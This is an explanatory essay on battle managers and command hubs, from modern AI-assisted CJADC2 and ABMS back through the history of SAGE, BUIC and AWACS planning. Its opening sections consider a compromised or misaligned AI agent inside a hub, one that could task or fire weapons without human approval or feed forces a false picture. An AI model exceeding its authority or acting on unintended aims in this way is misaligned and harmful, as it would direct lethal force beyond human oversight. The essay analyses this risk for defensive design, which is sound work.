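# AI battle managers as single points of command over networked forces

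## What a battle manager does and what it can command

Battle management means deciding which sensors, aircraft and weapons do what during a fight, and directing them as events change. In the U.S. Air Force, the people who do this are called air battle managers. They work at displays in ground centers or aboard surveillance aircraft, and they direct weapons that other people fire. In *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, an article from the Air Force office that runs the service's battle network, Brown (2025) compares an air battle manager to an offensive coordinator, the football coach who calls the plays but doesn't carry the ball.

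Battle management is one part of command and control (C2), the people, authority, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct forces. A sensor is anything that finds or tracks a target, such as a radar or a satellite. A shooter, or effector, is any unit or weapon that can act against the target. The sensor and shooter can belong to different aircraft or even different services, so somebody has to match them. Militaries often do this through a hub, which is a center or shared software system that many sensors and shooters use to coordinate. The U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Command and Control* (2025) calls the air operations center, the headquarters that plans and tasks air missions for a whole region, a hub.

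AI software now does some of the work inside these hubs. Such a system could be compromised, meaning that an outsider or insider has secretly altered it or taken it over, or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. What could each hub make its forces do, and would a compromised or misaligned system inside it gain that power?

### One engagement, from detection to strike

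A kill chain is the series of steps in attacking a target. The U.S. services usually count six: find the target, fix its position, track it, target it (choose what will attack it and get permission), engage it, and assess the result. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) writes common procedures for the U.S. services. Its *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024) sets out who speaks at each point in an interception of enemy aircraft and what they may order.

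Suppose an E-3 AWACS, a converted airliner with a rotating radar on top, picks up several aircraft flying toward friendly territory. Before any fighter turns toward them, a battle manager on the E-3, whom the manual calls the controller, sorts the radar contacts into groups. The controller then tells a flight of fighters by radio how many groups there are, where they are relative to an agreed reference point, their altitude and direction, and whether they are hostile.

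The next step is the commit, the decision to send the fighters against a group. Planners set the criteria beforehand. They might require that the group come within a certain distance of a defended site, threaten the route of a strike, or consist of particular aircraft types. Once the group meets the criteria, whoever holds commit authority, which may be the controller or the leader of the fighters, orders the commit. The regional commander delegates this authority, and the theater's standing instructions specify who holds it.

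As the fighters close in, they divide the groups among themselves. A pilot who calls "targeted" takes responsibility for one group, and the controller listens for mistakes. For example, if the pilot claims the south group but gives a position that matches another group, the controller corrects the call. If the pilot determines that the group is hostile, and the situation meets the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), the pilot may shoot.

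By this stage radio priority has passed from the controller to the pilots. ALSSA gives priority to whoever has the best grasp of the situation, and close to the enemy that is the crew in the fight. At around three to five nautical miles, or whenever the controller's equipment can no longer distinguish between the aircraft, the controller mostly keeps to warnings and answers. A fighter that gets through the fight can then ask for a new description of what remains. The battle manager therefore matters most at the start and in the middle of the chain, and less as the shot approaches.

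### Picture, recommendation, tasking, release

A battle manager may hold any of four powers over the forces it serves: to show what is there (the picture), propose an action (recommendation), send an order that units accept (tasking), or permit a weapon to fire (release).

A battle manager's picture of the battle matters most when a shooter's own sensors cannot locate the target. For example, when an enemy jams a fighter's radar, the pilot may know only the direction the jamming comes from. The pilot reports that bearing, and the controller replies with the range, altitude and identity of the nearest group of aircraft along it.

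A controller who lacks commit authority can still recommend a commit by saying "recommend Raptor commit" to a flight with the call sign Raptor, and the flight leader then decides. A controller who has the authority tasks the flight by dropping the first word and saying "Raptor commit", and the fighters go. ALSSA also provides for taskings sent as data messages, with no voice call.

The clearest example of control over weapons release is on the ground, at the U.S. Air Force's control and reporting centers. These radar facilities assign incoming aircraft to fighters and missile batteries. The Air Force notes that when friend is hard to tell from foe, such a center may be the lowest level with the authority to permit an engagement. Even a battery that has detected a target and has a missile ready must then wait for the center's permission.

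The U.S. Air Force uses a similar scheme. Its air defense commanders work through identification, commit and engagement authorities, which correspond roughly to picture, tasking and release. Air Force air defense doctrine favors delegating these authorities to the lowest practical level. Recommendation has no counterpart among them because anyone on the network may recommend without delegated authority.

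Control of the picture can be more dangerous than it looks beside the other three powers. A pilot who may fire on hostile aircraft, and who relies on the controller to say which aircraft are hostile, will fire on a false picture in good faith, so the hub can cause a wrongful attack without holding release. The pilot's own radar and eyes, and any second source that contradicts the first, limit the damage. Release is the more direct power, especially when the signal goes to a launcher that fires automatically, because a crew that receives permission to fire can still decline.

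### The right to order and the means to order

The Mitchell Institute (2023), an air power think tank, defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. But in Air Force doctrine, control is also a kind of authority, and a radar aircraft that directs fighters is doing battle management. Both versions separate command authority, the legal right to give an order, from the technical ability to send one, which depends on radios, codes, message formats and the habits of the people who receive orders.

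In one strike during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the right to choose the target and the means of sending it to the bomber belonged to different people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command From the Air*, planners confirmed and approved a Baghdad site where they thought Saddam Hussein was hiding. An AWACS over Iraq received the go-ahead and relayed the tasking and coordinates to a nearby B-1B bomber. The bomber's crew typed in the data, and twelve minutes later the target was in ruins. The planners and their commander had the right to choose the target, but the bomber received it in a message from the AWACS, and different coordinates would have reached the bomber the same way.

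Authority can also change while the equipment stays the same. An AWACS sometimes carries an airborne command element, a small staff that may redirect forces in the air commander's name. With that staff aboard, the aircraft can order fighters to take off or divert them to new missions. Without it, the crew has the same radios but not the authority to give those orders. When an aircraft first checks in, the controller verifies its position and identity, and the crew can test its secure radios. These checks help to establish that the right aircraft is on the right channel, but not that the person or program at the other end is acting within its authority.

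Often only a rule keeps commanders from using the control that their networks make possible. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) acknowledges that modern communications and displays allow direct control of missions from outside the cockpit, and that senior commanders had attempted something close to it in several recent operations. The Air Force judged this seldom, if ever, appropriate for fighting enemy air forces. Officers can be expected to follow that judgment about good practice, but the network can still carry the orders if they don't.

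### Combat clouds and CJADC2

A battle manager can command more as its network grows. A combat cloud is a network in which any sensor's data can reach any shooter, regardless of platform or service. A Navy ship might fire at a target that an Air Force aircraft found and an Army radar tracked. The Pentagon is trying to build something like this across all its services and allies through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The Air Force's contribution is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which began as a replacement for a radar aircraft and grew into a broader effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons.

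A cloud can work without a physical center, but it needs an agreed way to describe a target and a way to choose among thousands of possible pairings of sensor and shooter. A common data layer, shared software through which every application in a command system reads and writes the same data, can provide that agreement. This is convenient because everyone sees the same picture, but it also means that anyone with write access to the layer can change the picture for everyone at once.

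The Mitchell Institute (2021) described ABMS as using machine learning and automation to process, filter and direct information from sensors to shooters, and argued that the Air Force should keep human battle managers in the system for missions where risk calls for judgment. In *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), a National Academies expert committee reviewed the program and recommended an AI strategy that would cover the software, the chain of command and the authorization of weapon release among several services. The committee presumably considered the questions of command and authorization unsettled.

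### Losing the hub and losing control of it

A single point of command is a part that lets whoever controls it direct much of the force, whereas a single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system from working. People confuse the two because the same part can be both, but their remedies conflict.

Suppose one center directs forty missile batteries, each of which obeys any order carrying the center's digital credentials. If a bomb destroys the center, the batteries lose their common direction. The usual remedy is to build two more centers with the same software and credentials, so that an enemy must destroy all three to silence the system. But this also makes it easier for an intruder to take command of the batteries, because compromising any one center is enough, and each has its own staff, entrances and network connections to attack. If all three get their software from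 the same supplier, a single corrupted update might give an intruder control of them all.

The batteries could require two centers to confirm each order, which would stop an intruder who controlled only one. But a single surviving center could then no longer command the batteries, so the network would lose some of its protection against bombing. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many centers run copies of the battle manager, how many must approve an order, and whether the copies can fail independently.

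Military writing about hubs mostly concerns the danger of losing one. The U.S. Air Force considers the air operations center a good candidate for redundancy planning because it is valuable and hard to back up. Its four battle control centers, in New York, Washington, Alaska and Hawaii, can work alone if they lose their connections and can cover for one another if one goes down. The Air Force also wants to delegate more authority to commanders below the regional level, partly because relying only on a regional headquarters gives an enemy an obvious target.

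This kind of delegation protects against takeover better than copying does, because a captured local center would have the authority to direct only its own operations. It may still be able to direct more than that, since the same doctrine calls for a standard suite of systems that scales from a single wing up to the whole theater. Authority would then be spread across many sites running much the same software, and that software could become the single point of command.

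Forces can also keep fighting when a hub falls behind. On April 13, 2024, Iran launched some 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower* gives the recollections of American crews who flew against them. Major Clayton Wicks, the squadron's link to the operations center, saw a message that one F-16 had run out of missiles and realized that command and control could not keep up. An F-15E crew serving as mission commanders, Major Benjamin Coffey and Captain Lacie Hester, told other aircraft where to go. Most of the fighters fired all eight of their missiles within about twenty minutes. They could do this because the crews could already see the situation on their own radars and somebody had delegated authority to task the other aircraft. This is good evidence that the force could keep fighting when its hub fell behind, but nothing that night tested whether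 the crews would have refused a false order from a hub that was working properly.

### Optimizers and agents

"AI" in a command system can mean two different kinds of program. One is a narrow optimizer, which solves a fixed problem. Its designers give it, say, a list of targets with a value for each, a list of weapons with their ranges and chances of success, and a rule that no missile may go to two targets. It returns the pairing with the highest score, using arithmetic that a person could check on a small case. It can be badly wrong if the values are wrong, and an intruder who alters the values can turn it against its owners. It does not look for another route to a high score by writing to a colleague or changing its own inputs, because those moves are not part of the problem it solves.

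A language-model agent is a program built around a model trained on large amounts of text. Its users give it a goal and a set of tools, and it chooses its own steps. If asked to protect refueling aircraft until morning, it might query the operational picture, request that a satellite look somewhere new, run an optimizer to pair weapons with threats, and write up a course of action. A course of action is a proposed plan that states which forces do what, in what order, by which route and with what support. Because nobody scripts these steps in advance, the agent is useful in situations its designers did not foresee, but its behavior is also harder to test exhaustively.

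Both optimizers and agents can be compromised. Misalignment, where a system chooses its own steps toward unintended aims, is mainly a worry for agents, although an optimizer with a badly written objective can also do plenty of harm. In either case, the outcome depends on which of the four powers the program has. An agent that can only recommend needs a person to approve its plan, and that person may be careful or may be tired and inclined to click "accept". If the agent has credentials for tasking, it can act without that approval. The U.S. Air Force describes the aim of ABMS as an "AI-powered" command system, which could mean either an optimizer with no outgoing channel or an agent that can send orders.

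## SAGE: the first computerized battle manager, 1953 to 1961

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a U.S. Air Force system for defending North America against Soviet bombers, used the first computers to do part of a battle manager's job. The Air Force picked their design in 1953, declared the first center operational in June 1958, and had almost the whole network running by the end of 1961. Unlike an agent, SAGE ran fixed calculations, such as the heading a fighter should fly to meet a bomber, but it ran them for radars, fighter bases and missile sites across much of a continent.

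### Plotting by hand

Before SAGE, a radar operator read an aircraft's position off a scope and passed it on by telephone or teletype to a receiving center, where someone plotted it by hand. According to Thomas Sturm's official Air Force history, the information was so old by the time it reached senior commanders, at the end of this chain, that lieutenant colonels made the decisions in exercises. The generals had the legal right to direct the battle, but only officers well below them in rank had information recent enough to do so.

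The Air Force also asked civilians to watch for bombers, through the Ground Observer Corps. The historian Paul Edwards described the corps in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public lecture on SAGE at the Computer Museum History Center. At its peak, the corps had 8,000 posts and 305,000 volunteers, who telephoned their sightings to the nearest air base. Many of the bombers they reported were actually airliners or birds. Commanders ignored the reports because real bombers would have arrived before anyone finished checking them.

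*The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, McMullen's history for the Air Defense Command, reports claims that the 75-station radar network under construction in late 1950 would stop only 5 to 30 percent of an attacking bomber force. Two universities offered to automate the network. The University of Michigan's design would have left control of the air battle in roughly 25 direction centers, while the design from Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had set up for air defense research, would have placed it in fewer than ten higher-level centers.

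The Air Defense Command, which would have to use the system, preferred Michigan's. In May 1953 the general in charge of Air Force research told the command that the service had chosen Lincoln's, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here." News of a Soviet thermonuclear test that August weakened the remaining opposition to the expense. In October the National Security Council approved automatic data handling as part of an air defense program that it priced at $20 billion over five years.

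### From radar return to interception

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center. This was a windowless blockhouse with two AN/FSQ-7 computers, one running and one on standby. The equipment in each center weighed 250 tons and used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes. *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual from IBM, which built the computers, traces the flow of information through the building.

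Equipment at the long-range radar sites turned each return into a digital message and sent it over a telephone circuit to the direction center. Smaller "gap-filler" radars covered the spaces between the big ones, and the direction center did more of the processing for these. A receiver there separated the incoming pulses and counted them. The counts when a target pulse arrived gave the target's range and bearing from the radar.

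Gap-filler radars also picked up unwanted echoes from the ground. Each return appeared on a scope as a blue flash followed by a longer yellow glow, and a light-sensitive tube above the screen passed only the blue flashes to the computer. An operator removed the ground echoes by painting over them with a liquid that blocked blue light. The computer no longer received them, but the operator could still see their yellow glow.

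The computer then automatically joined successive returns into tracks, which are running records of each aircraft's position and direction. Tracking operators monitored the tracks and could select one on the screen with a light gun, a hand-held pointer, to feed it back to the computer.

Identification was partly automatic. Aircraft with the right transponder were identified automatically. For the others, staff entered flight plans on punched cards, and the computer continuously compared the plans with the radar tracks, counted each departure from the planned course and alerted the staff. Pilots crossing the coast also had to keep to set corridors, give check words and fly check maneuvers. People handled the remaining cases. In an Air Force film that opened the 1998 lecture, operators in the identification section determine that a group of unknown tracks is hostile.

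The film then shows a senior director and a senior weapons director assessing the raid and handing the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and assigns the interception to an intercept director. According to the encyclopedia article *Semi Automatic Ground Environment*, the computer calculated which defenses were within range of each target. An operator chose one with the light gun and issued the command to attack, which the system sent to the base by teleprinter.

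Once the fighters were in the air, the computer calculated their course and sent it to them by data link while the intercept director supervised. Controllers could also use voice. The computer guided each fighter close enough for the pilot to lock on to the target and fire, then guided it home. Later additions let SAGE send its tracking data to the autopilots of some interceptors, and to Bomarc, an unmanned long-range missile, with no operator in between.

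### What a direction center could command

Of the four powers, a direction center had the most complete control over the picture. Its computer generated the displays that the weapons staff used, and their superiors relied on it indirectly. Several sectors made up a division, whose combat center supervised the battle, allocated weapons among the sectors and ordered states of alert. The combat center's computer, the AN/FSQ-8, built its map from the direction centers' summaries rather than raw radar data, so a false track created in one sector could have reached the division commander looking like any other track. A neighboring sector with overlapping radar coverage might have caught the error.

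The center could also recommend possible responses on the computer's display and task fighters, which took off on the center's orders. In the sequence the film shows, there was always a person between the recommendation and the tasking.

The pilot of a manned interceptor fired its rockets, and could presumably hold fire on seeing an airliner. Bomarc had no pilot, so launching one combined tasking and release in a single act, which someone at a console carried out based on the computer's track. A saboteur who controlled the program could have hidden a raid, invented one, or sent fighters to empty sky. To bring down a friendly aircraft, the saboteur would have had to fool both the console crew and the pilot if the weapon was a manned fighter, but only the crew if it was a Bomarc.

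An attacker could also have entered the system through the links between centers. Direction centers exchanged data automatically over shared telephone circuits, and each message carried a code for its destination. The receiving equipment accepted any message addressed to its own center or to all centers. This check kept messages from reaching the wrong center, but it did not distinguish a genuine sender from an impostor with access to the line.

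SAGE's software was more centralized than its buildings. Lincoln Laboratory agreed to write one master program for all the direction centers and another for the combat centers, which programmers would then adapt to each site's geography, radars and weapons. In June 1956 the laboratory admitted that it was almost a year behind on the master program, and the first center's opening slipped from July 1957 to July 1958. Because the centers shared master programs, a corrupted one could have spread through the network. The standby computer could check the active one's operations and help catch a burned-out tube, but it was a poor defense against a flaw that both machines shared. An insider would have been well placed to plant such a flaw, and some 7,000 programmers worked on SAGE during its design, according to a 1999 *Wired* article reproduced in Radomes' *SAGE Documents*.

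### Fewer centers and fewer commanders

The number of centers depended largely on how much radar data one computer could take in. Lincoln's first rule, from 1953, allowed each direction center either two long-range radars and 22 gap-fillers or six long-range radars and two gap-fillers. Each additional long-range radar used as much capacity as five gap-fillers. On this basis the Air Defense Command planned 46 direction centers.

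In 1955 Lincoln advised that the computer could handle more radars than Lincoln had previously thought, so planners enlarged the sectors and cut the number of automated centers to 32. In 1957 the Air Defense Command raised its own estimate of the computer's capacity and dropped three more centers. In McMullen's account, each center came to control more weapons at this stage because of better machines and a tight budget, not because anyone had set out to do this.

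The Air Force ended up building even fewer. Sturm's history counts 21 direction centers and 3 combat centers by the end of 1961. The first plan had more than twice as many direction centers. The history also records that SAGE removed an echelon of command, so fewer commanders directed as many weapons as before. Other counts differ slightly. The Computer Museum History Center gives 22 direction centers, the last finished in 1963. That would match Sturm's figure if the extra one is the Canadian center at North Bay, which FortWiki's *SAGE Direction Centers* dates to 1963. MITRE, a research corporation that did much of the engineering, lists 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers, perhaps because its 24 includes the 3 combat centers.

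In January 1953 Lincoln also suggested placing three computers at separate sites within each sector, each receiving the same data and able to run the battle for the entire sector. The Air Defense Command rejected this because it would have required too much staff and communications, and chose to put two computers in one building instead. Three sites would have been harder to destroy, which mattered more once the Soviet Union had missiles that could hit the centers, but they would also have given an intruder more ways in.

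### The Army's missiles

SAGE's designers planned it for the Air Force's fighters, but the Army owned the antiaircraft guns and Nike missiles that defended particular cities and bases. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put all the services' air defense forces under a joint headquarters, the Continental Air Defense Command, led by an Air Force general. In December 1955 the command called a conference to plan how SAGE would control the Army's weapons, and the Army's representatives immediately objected.

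Their commander, Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, argued that if SAGE assigned a target to each battery, the Army could not distribute its own fire when the enemy jammed SAGE's radars or disrupted its communications, both of which he considered likely. Antiaircraft missiles reached their targets quickly and a battery could switch targets almost instantly, and he thought control from a distant center would waste this flexibility. He welcomed early warning and target information from the Air Force but wrote that anything more would be harmful: "detailed control will most certainly degrade it."

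General Earle Partridge, who ran the joint headquarters, replied that the country might never have enough firepower, had none to waste, and could not afford two sets of equipment. Pilots also wanted control over the batteries for their own safety. A fighter chasing a bomber could easily fly into airspace that the Army defended, and interceptor crews were convinced that gunners shot at anything in the air and identified it afterward.

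Partridge and Mickelsen disagreed about which situation to plan for. Central assignment uses scarce missiles better as long as the center works and can reach the batteries, but a battery that can choose its own targets is more useful when the center is gone. Partridge had the stronger case for the opening of a raid, and Mickelsen for what might follow. In McMullen's account, both men worried about losing the center or doing without it, and neither seems to have asked what the batteries should do if the center's orders were wrong.

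The two headquarters wrote separate plans. In March 1956, Partridge issued a plan that used nothing from the Army's, with a note that neither the Army nor the Navy agreed to it. The Joint Chiefs split along the same lines. In June, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson gave SAGE complete control of all weapons for the air defense of the United States. He also gave the Army Missile Master, its own computerized system for directing batteries, and SAGE's commands would pass through it.

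SAGE then had authority to task the Army's missiles but no automatic way to do so. It sent data at 1,300 bits per second and the Army's Missile Master at 750, so engineers needed a converter. They also needed a message format that both systems could read and a SAGE program that covered antiaircraft weapons. Eighteen months after Wilson's decision, nobody had tested the connection, because the first Missile Master was not yet working.

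### How well it worked

SAGE never faced a bomber raid, so the evidence about its performance comes from trials, specifications and the arguments of people who watched it develop. The first trials used a model system on Cape Cod, built around an experimental computer called Whirlwind. At the end of 1953 Lincoln was preparing to test it on up to 64 aircraft tracks, using data from one long-range and two short-range radars. IBM describes the 1953 work as a search for obvious problems and says the 1954 version was meant to produce statistics on capacity and accuracy. Good results on those measures would show that a computer could follow aircraft, but they would be much weaker evidence of how many bombers would get through if they jammed the radars and flew low.

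SAGE's specifications called for a direction center to follow 400 tracks at once, but in 1956 Lincoln revealed that the computers then being built would manage about 100. They had too little memory, so IBM began work on replacing the 8,000-register memory with one of 65,000. It hoped to have the larger memory ready for the fifteenth computer and to refit the earlier ones later. Until then, a large raid on top of ordinary air traffic could have overloaded a center even without enemy tampering. Partridge still thought a degraded SAGE was a vast improvement on plotting by hand, and he may well have been right, given how poor the old system was.

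In 1957 two members of a House committee asked whether SAGE was sluggish and inadequate, as published reports claimed. Most of the Air Force's witnesses said little in its defense except that the National Security Council had ordered an automated system and that they were building the best one they could.

Dag Spicer, a museum curator quoted in the *Wired* article, said that flocks of birds above Newfoundland fooled SAGE more than once. The system did better with cooperative aircraft. MITRE's *The Integration of Air Traffic Control and Air Defense* (1959) reports a successful experiment, CHARM, in which SAGE assisted civilian air traffic controllers.

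Edwards's doubts go beyond the computers. He told the 1998 audience that the best result in the history of air defense was the Battle of Britain, when the defenders shot down about 10 percent of the attacking planes. That was enough against conventional bombs, but if half a dozen bombers with nuclear weapons got through, it would be a catastrophe. A study group that met at Lincoln in 1952 hoped that new technology might raise the kill rate to between 60 and 70 percent. Even at 70 percent, 30 out of every 100 bombers would have reached their targets, so SAGE could have worked as designed and still failed to protect the cities.

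Edwards also argues that the Air Force didn't expect to need a continental defense, because it planned to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground before they took off. Its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had told Congress in 1953 that any defense that stopped a quarter of the attackers was highly capable, and that money was better spent on the offensive force. Winkler (1997) is more favorable in *Strategic Air Defense*, a history for the Air Force's Air Combat Command, and counts the ability to defend against bombers among American advantages in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. No bombers attacked during the crisis, so it didn't test the defense, but even a defense that would let many through might have made an attack look less attractive.

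In the late 1950s, the Air Force began developing nearly two dozen computerized command and control systems, most of them descended in some way from SAGE, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a dissertation on air defense and nuclear command.

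## How missiles exposed the SAGE centers, 1958 to the 1980s

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, less than nine months before the first SAGE center opened. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) now looked feasible and likely, and SAGE could neither detect one nor direct anything against it. McMullen writes in *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965* that a handful of missiles could have crippled the defense against bombers because the SAGE blockhouses were so conspicuous.

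The missiles would also have arrived before the bombers. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, explains that the Arctic radar line was still useful in the 1960s because it gave Soviet bombers a reason to stay out of its range until American radars could detect the missiles. That would have delayed the bombers by three or four hours. By the time they reached the fighters, the direction centers might have been gone for most of that time.

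A SAGE blockhouse could withstand about 5 pounds per square inch of overpressure, the extra pressure in a blast wave. More centers would have made the network somewhat more likely to survive an attack, but the Air Force had built only 21 of the 32 automated direction centers it once planned. In a fallback called Mode II, centers could extend their control to cover for one another, but only if neighboring centers survived.

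### Super Combat Centers

In the spring of 1958, IBM announced a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The company claimed it would run seven times as fast as SAGE's machines, and it was so much smaller that a control center might fit underground. The Air Defense Command was interested but cautious. Its vice commander, Lieutenant General Roy Lynn, said in May that the command would keep supporting a different idea, which was to give each small group of radar stations a computer to run the local battle if SAGE went down. The Air Force spent two years planning for bunkers but eventually built something close to this backup system.

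The bunker plan of November 1958 proposed ten Super Combat Centers, nine in the United States and one in Canada. Each would control an area about 1,000 miles square containing two to four direction centers, and could take over for any or all of them if they failed. The buildings would withstand pressure of at least 100 pounds per square inch, and a revised plan raised this to 200. The Air Force approved the idea on February 5, 1959.

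Two accounts differ on how much of the country one of these centers could have controlled. Wainstein and colleagues write that each of the nine American centers could have run the detailed battle anywhere in the country. McMullen, whose account they follow closely, says only that the nine could have done so, apparently meaning all of them together. His version fits the rest of the plan better, since each center was to take over sectors in its own area. On that reading, an intruder in one center would have gained command of a large region, but not the whole country.

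The revised plan, published in June 1959, also set out six conditions in which the defense might have to operate. Normally the Super Combat Center and its direction centers would all be working. If the direction centers were gone, the Super Combat Center would control the whole area. If the Super Combat Center was gone, the direction centers would carry on with much less scope, and one of them could take over an adjacent sector. If no part of SAGE was working, a control center of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint headquarters of the United States and Canada, would direct a small local battle. In the last condition, the interceptor squadrons would fight on their own.

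On the day this plan came out, the Department of Defense published a second plan that cut the ten centers to seven. Congress had demanded the second plan after Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy admitted he had been unable to make up his mind about air defense. In December the department froze all equipment purchases for the centers, and around February 1, 1960, it finished a study that recommended against hardening SAGE because of the cost.

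The Air Defense Command and NORAD replied that an unhardened system would cost more. This is hard to reconcile with the command's own 1958 plan, which priced the hardened system at $2.467 billion through fiscal year 1964 and the unhardened one at $2.195 billion. The two headquarters may have had better figures by then, but McMullen doesn't give them. Both headquarters conceded that the unhardened system would be ready more than a year earlier. On March 30 the Air Force told NORAD that it had canceled all the Super Combat Centers, citing severe limits on resources and more urgent military needs. The bunker at North Bay, Ontario, which had been planned as one of them, got a vacuum-tube computer instead.

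It isn't clear that the bunkers would have been worth the money. Wainstein and colleagues argue that hardening national command posts seemed sensible while missiles were inaccurate. Better weapons later made it only marginally effective, which those responsible for the posts were slow to acknowledge. The Super Combat Centers would have opened in 1963 and 1964 at the earliest, so they might have been useful for only a few years.

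### SAGE as a system for use before the battle

In the same letter that canceled the bunkers, the Air Force suggested sending up fighters as soon as the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System detected an attack. Controllers at 60 radar stations around the edge of the continent would then direct the fighters by hand. The warning system's first radar site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on September 30, 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system reported as a possible missile threat. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile force, treated the alarm as false, and they had some reason to doubt it because the system had not predicted any points of impact. If a hub had launched fighters automatically on such a warning, no one could have checked for predicted impact points first.

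NORAD preferred nine control centers, each covering an area about the size of a SAGE sector. They would use older equipment to direct fighters and the Army's Missile Master to direct Nike missiles, but NORAD had not yet found a way to control Bomarc. The Air Force accepted the idea as a stopgap but refused to pay for automatic data links, and it asked for a proper study of how to back up SAGE. NORAD and the Air Defense Command spent the next several months revising their answer. In March 1961 the Air Force complained that several of the stations they had chosen, including one on an air base in Florida, would probably not survive.

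Robert McNamara, by then secretary of defense, asked the Pentagon's research and engineering office to compare running SAGE as planned, adding to it, and closing it. In May 1961 the office advised him to keep SAGE, but only as a "pre-battle system." It also recommended spending much of the money planned for better bomber-detection radars on a backup that could survive an attack. On June 5, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the Air Force, which had not yet finished SAGE, to go ahead with a backup that would direct the fighters in a war.

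### BUIC, the dispersed backup

Everyone now agreed that SAGE needed a backup, but they disagreed about how many centers it should have. In July 1961 NORAD asked for small computers at 70 radar stations, or as McMullen puts it, "a little SAGE to back up the big SAGE." The Air Defense Command wanted 29 centers, placed to protect the Strategic Air Command's missile sites, while NORAD wanted the backup to follow the SAGE sectors. Canada proposed 22, one for each sector, to save on running costs, although it accepted that each center would then be a more attractive target. The formal plan of January 1962 set the number at 34, including four in Canada, and named the system Backup Interceptor Control (BUIC).

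The Air Defense Command chose sites at least 15 miles from any expected target and looked for good radar coverage and nearby fighter bases. Each center's computer would take data from five long-range radars, follow 40 tracks and control 10 interceptions at once. The limit of five radars kept the equipment small and cheap. To help pay for the equipment, the Air Force cut its planned purchases of one height-finding radar from 50 to 24 and reduced other improvements to the radar network, expecting to free about $100 million.

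The computers would take years to arrive, so the first phase, BUIC I, used existing equipment and manual control. The complete manual system reached its initial capability by December 1, 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. The planners had counted on Canadian radar stations without getting Canada's formal agreement. An American liaison unit in Ottawa warned that the plan "essentially stops at the border," and BUIC I went into service with no Canadian stations.

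The computerized phase, BUIC II, would give a remote radar station most of a direction center's powers, though over fewer weapons. Burroughs Corporation's *AN/GSA-51 Radar Course Directing Group*, a fact sheet on the equipment the company built for these centers, describes a procedure much like SAGE's. The operator assigned a weapon to a target, and the computer calculated and sent the launch and guidance commands.

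The listed functions include automatically transmitting "pre-launch and fire command" after an operator's input. The centers were to control Bomarc missiles as well as manned fighters, so assigning a weapon might both task and release it, as it did at a SAGE console. Dispersal therefore gave an intruder many more consoles from which to launch a missile, most of them at isolated radar stations.

In 1962, MITRE studied making the centers still harder to hit by putting each computer in vans that would move at random among three sites about 25 miles apart. MITRE also suggested enlarging the computer so that it could follow 100 tracks and control 20 interceptions. NORAD recommended replacing SAGE with 38 of these mobile centers. McNamara praised the proposal as imaginative but declined to fund anything beyond BUIC in the next budget.

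### McNamara and the Air Force on cost

In November 1962 McNamara also proposed shrinking SAGE by closing 10 direction centers and 22 long-range radars, which would save $100 million a year in operating expenses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the cuts were too sharp and too soon. McNamara reduced them to six direction centers and 17 radars, and President Kennedy approved. The Air Force closed most of these during 1963.

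He had a reasonable case, because the centers were expensive to run and would probably be among the first things a Soviet missile attack destroyed. In January 1963 he told the Air Force that he wanted "a low fixed-cost ground environment" that could change if the bomber threat grew or shrank. Wainstein and colleagues describe a similar shift in warning systems, which in the 1950s existed mainly to alert the air defenses. By the 1960s they were more valuable for getting American bombers off the ground and giving national leaders time to decide.

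The commanders mostly objected to the timing. When the Pentagon proposed closing four more direction centers, General John Gerhart, who led the Continental Air Defense Command, wrote in October 1963 that SAGE would lose nearly all its internal backup. BUIC II could not make up for this loss, because its designers had meant it to support a complete SAGE system. Only ten BUIC II centers would be ready by the middle of 1965, and together they could control about 100 interceptions, enough for less than 10 percent of the available weapons. At about ten interceptions per center, even all 34 BUIC II centers could have controlled only about a third of those weapons at once.

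Gerhart was right to worry about the gap, because McNamara was closing parts of SAGE before the backup could do their work. The date for the first BUIC II center slipped from October 1964 to September 1965, long after the first six direction centers had closed. NORAD also expected each manual BUIC station that received a computer to be out of action for four to seven months while it was installed. McNamara may still have been right that SAGE was a poor place to spend money.

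As an alternative, NORAD and the Air Defense Command recommended in 1964 that SAGE be completely replaced with 39 sets of improved BUIC equipment, most of them in control centers and four in higher-level combat centers. McNamara's staff doubted the cost estimates and thought the project might cost $200 million. In November the Pentagon chose a compromise of 12 SAGE direction centers backed up by 14 BUIC II centers. Nineteen improved centers, called BUIC III, would later replace the 14. The Pentagon judged that this would work about as well as the full replacement and cost considerably less. McMullen doesn't say how the Pentagon compared the two plans' effectiveness.

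### The proposal to put the hub in the air

An enemy with enough accurate missiles could find and destroy any ground center. In October 1962 the Air Defense Command asked for an aircraft that could do the work of a BUIC center. It would cruise at 35,000 feet and spend at least 12 hours on station 1,000 miles from its base. A few would fly random patrols in peacetime, and the rest would wait on the ground, ready to take off within 5 to 15 minutes. By the end of that year the project had become the Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS).

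McNamara's call for a cheaper system led to the *Continental Air Defense Study*, which Major General Arthur Agan directed and finished in May 1963. It recommended replacing SAGE between 1966 and 1975 with 46 improved BUIC centers and 42 AWACS aircraft. Each center would accept data from ten radar sites instead of five. The aircraft would extend surveillance and battle control forward of the ground network.

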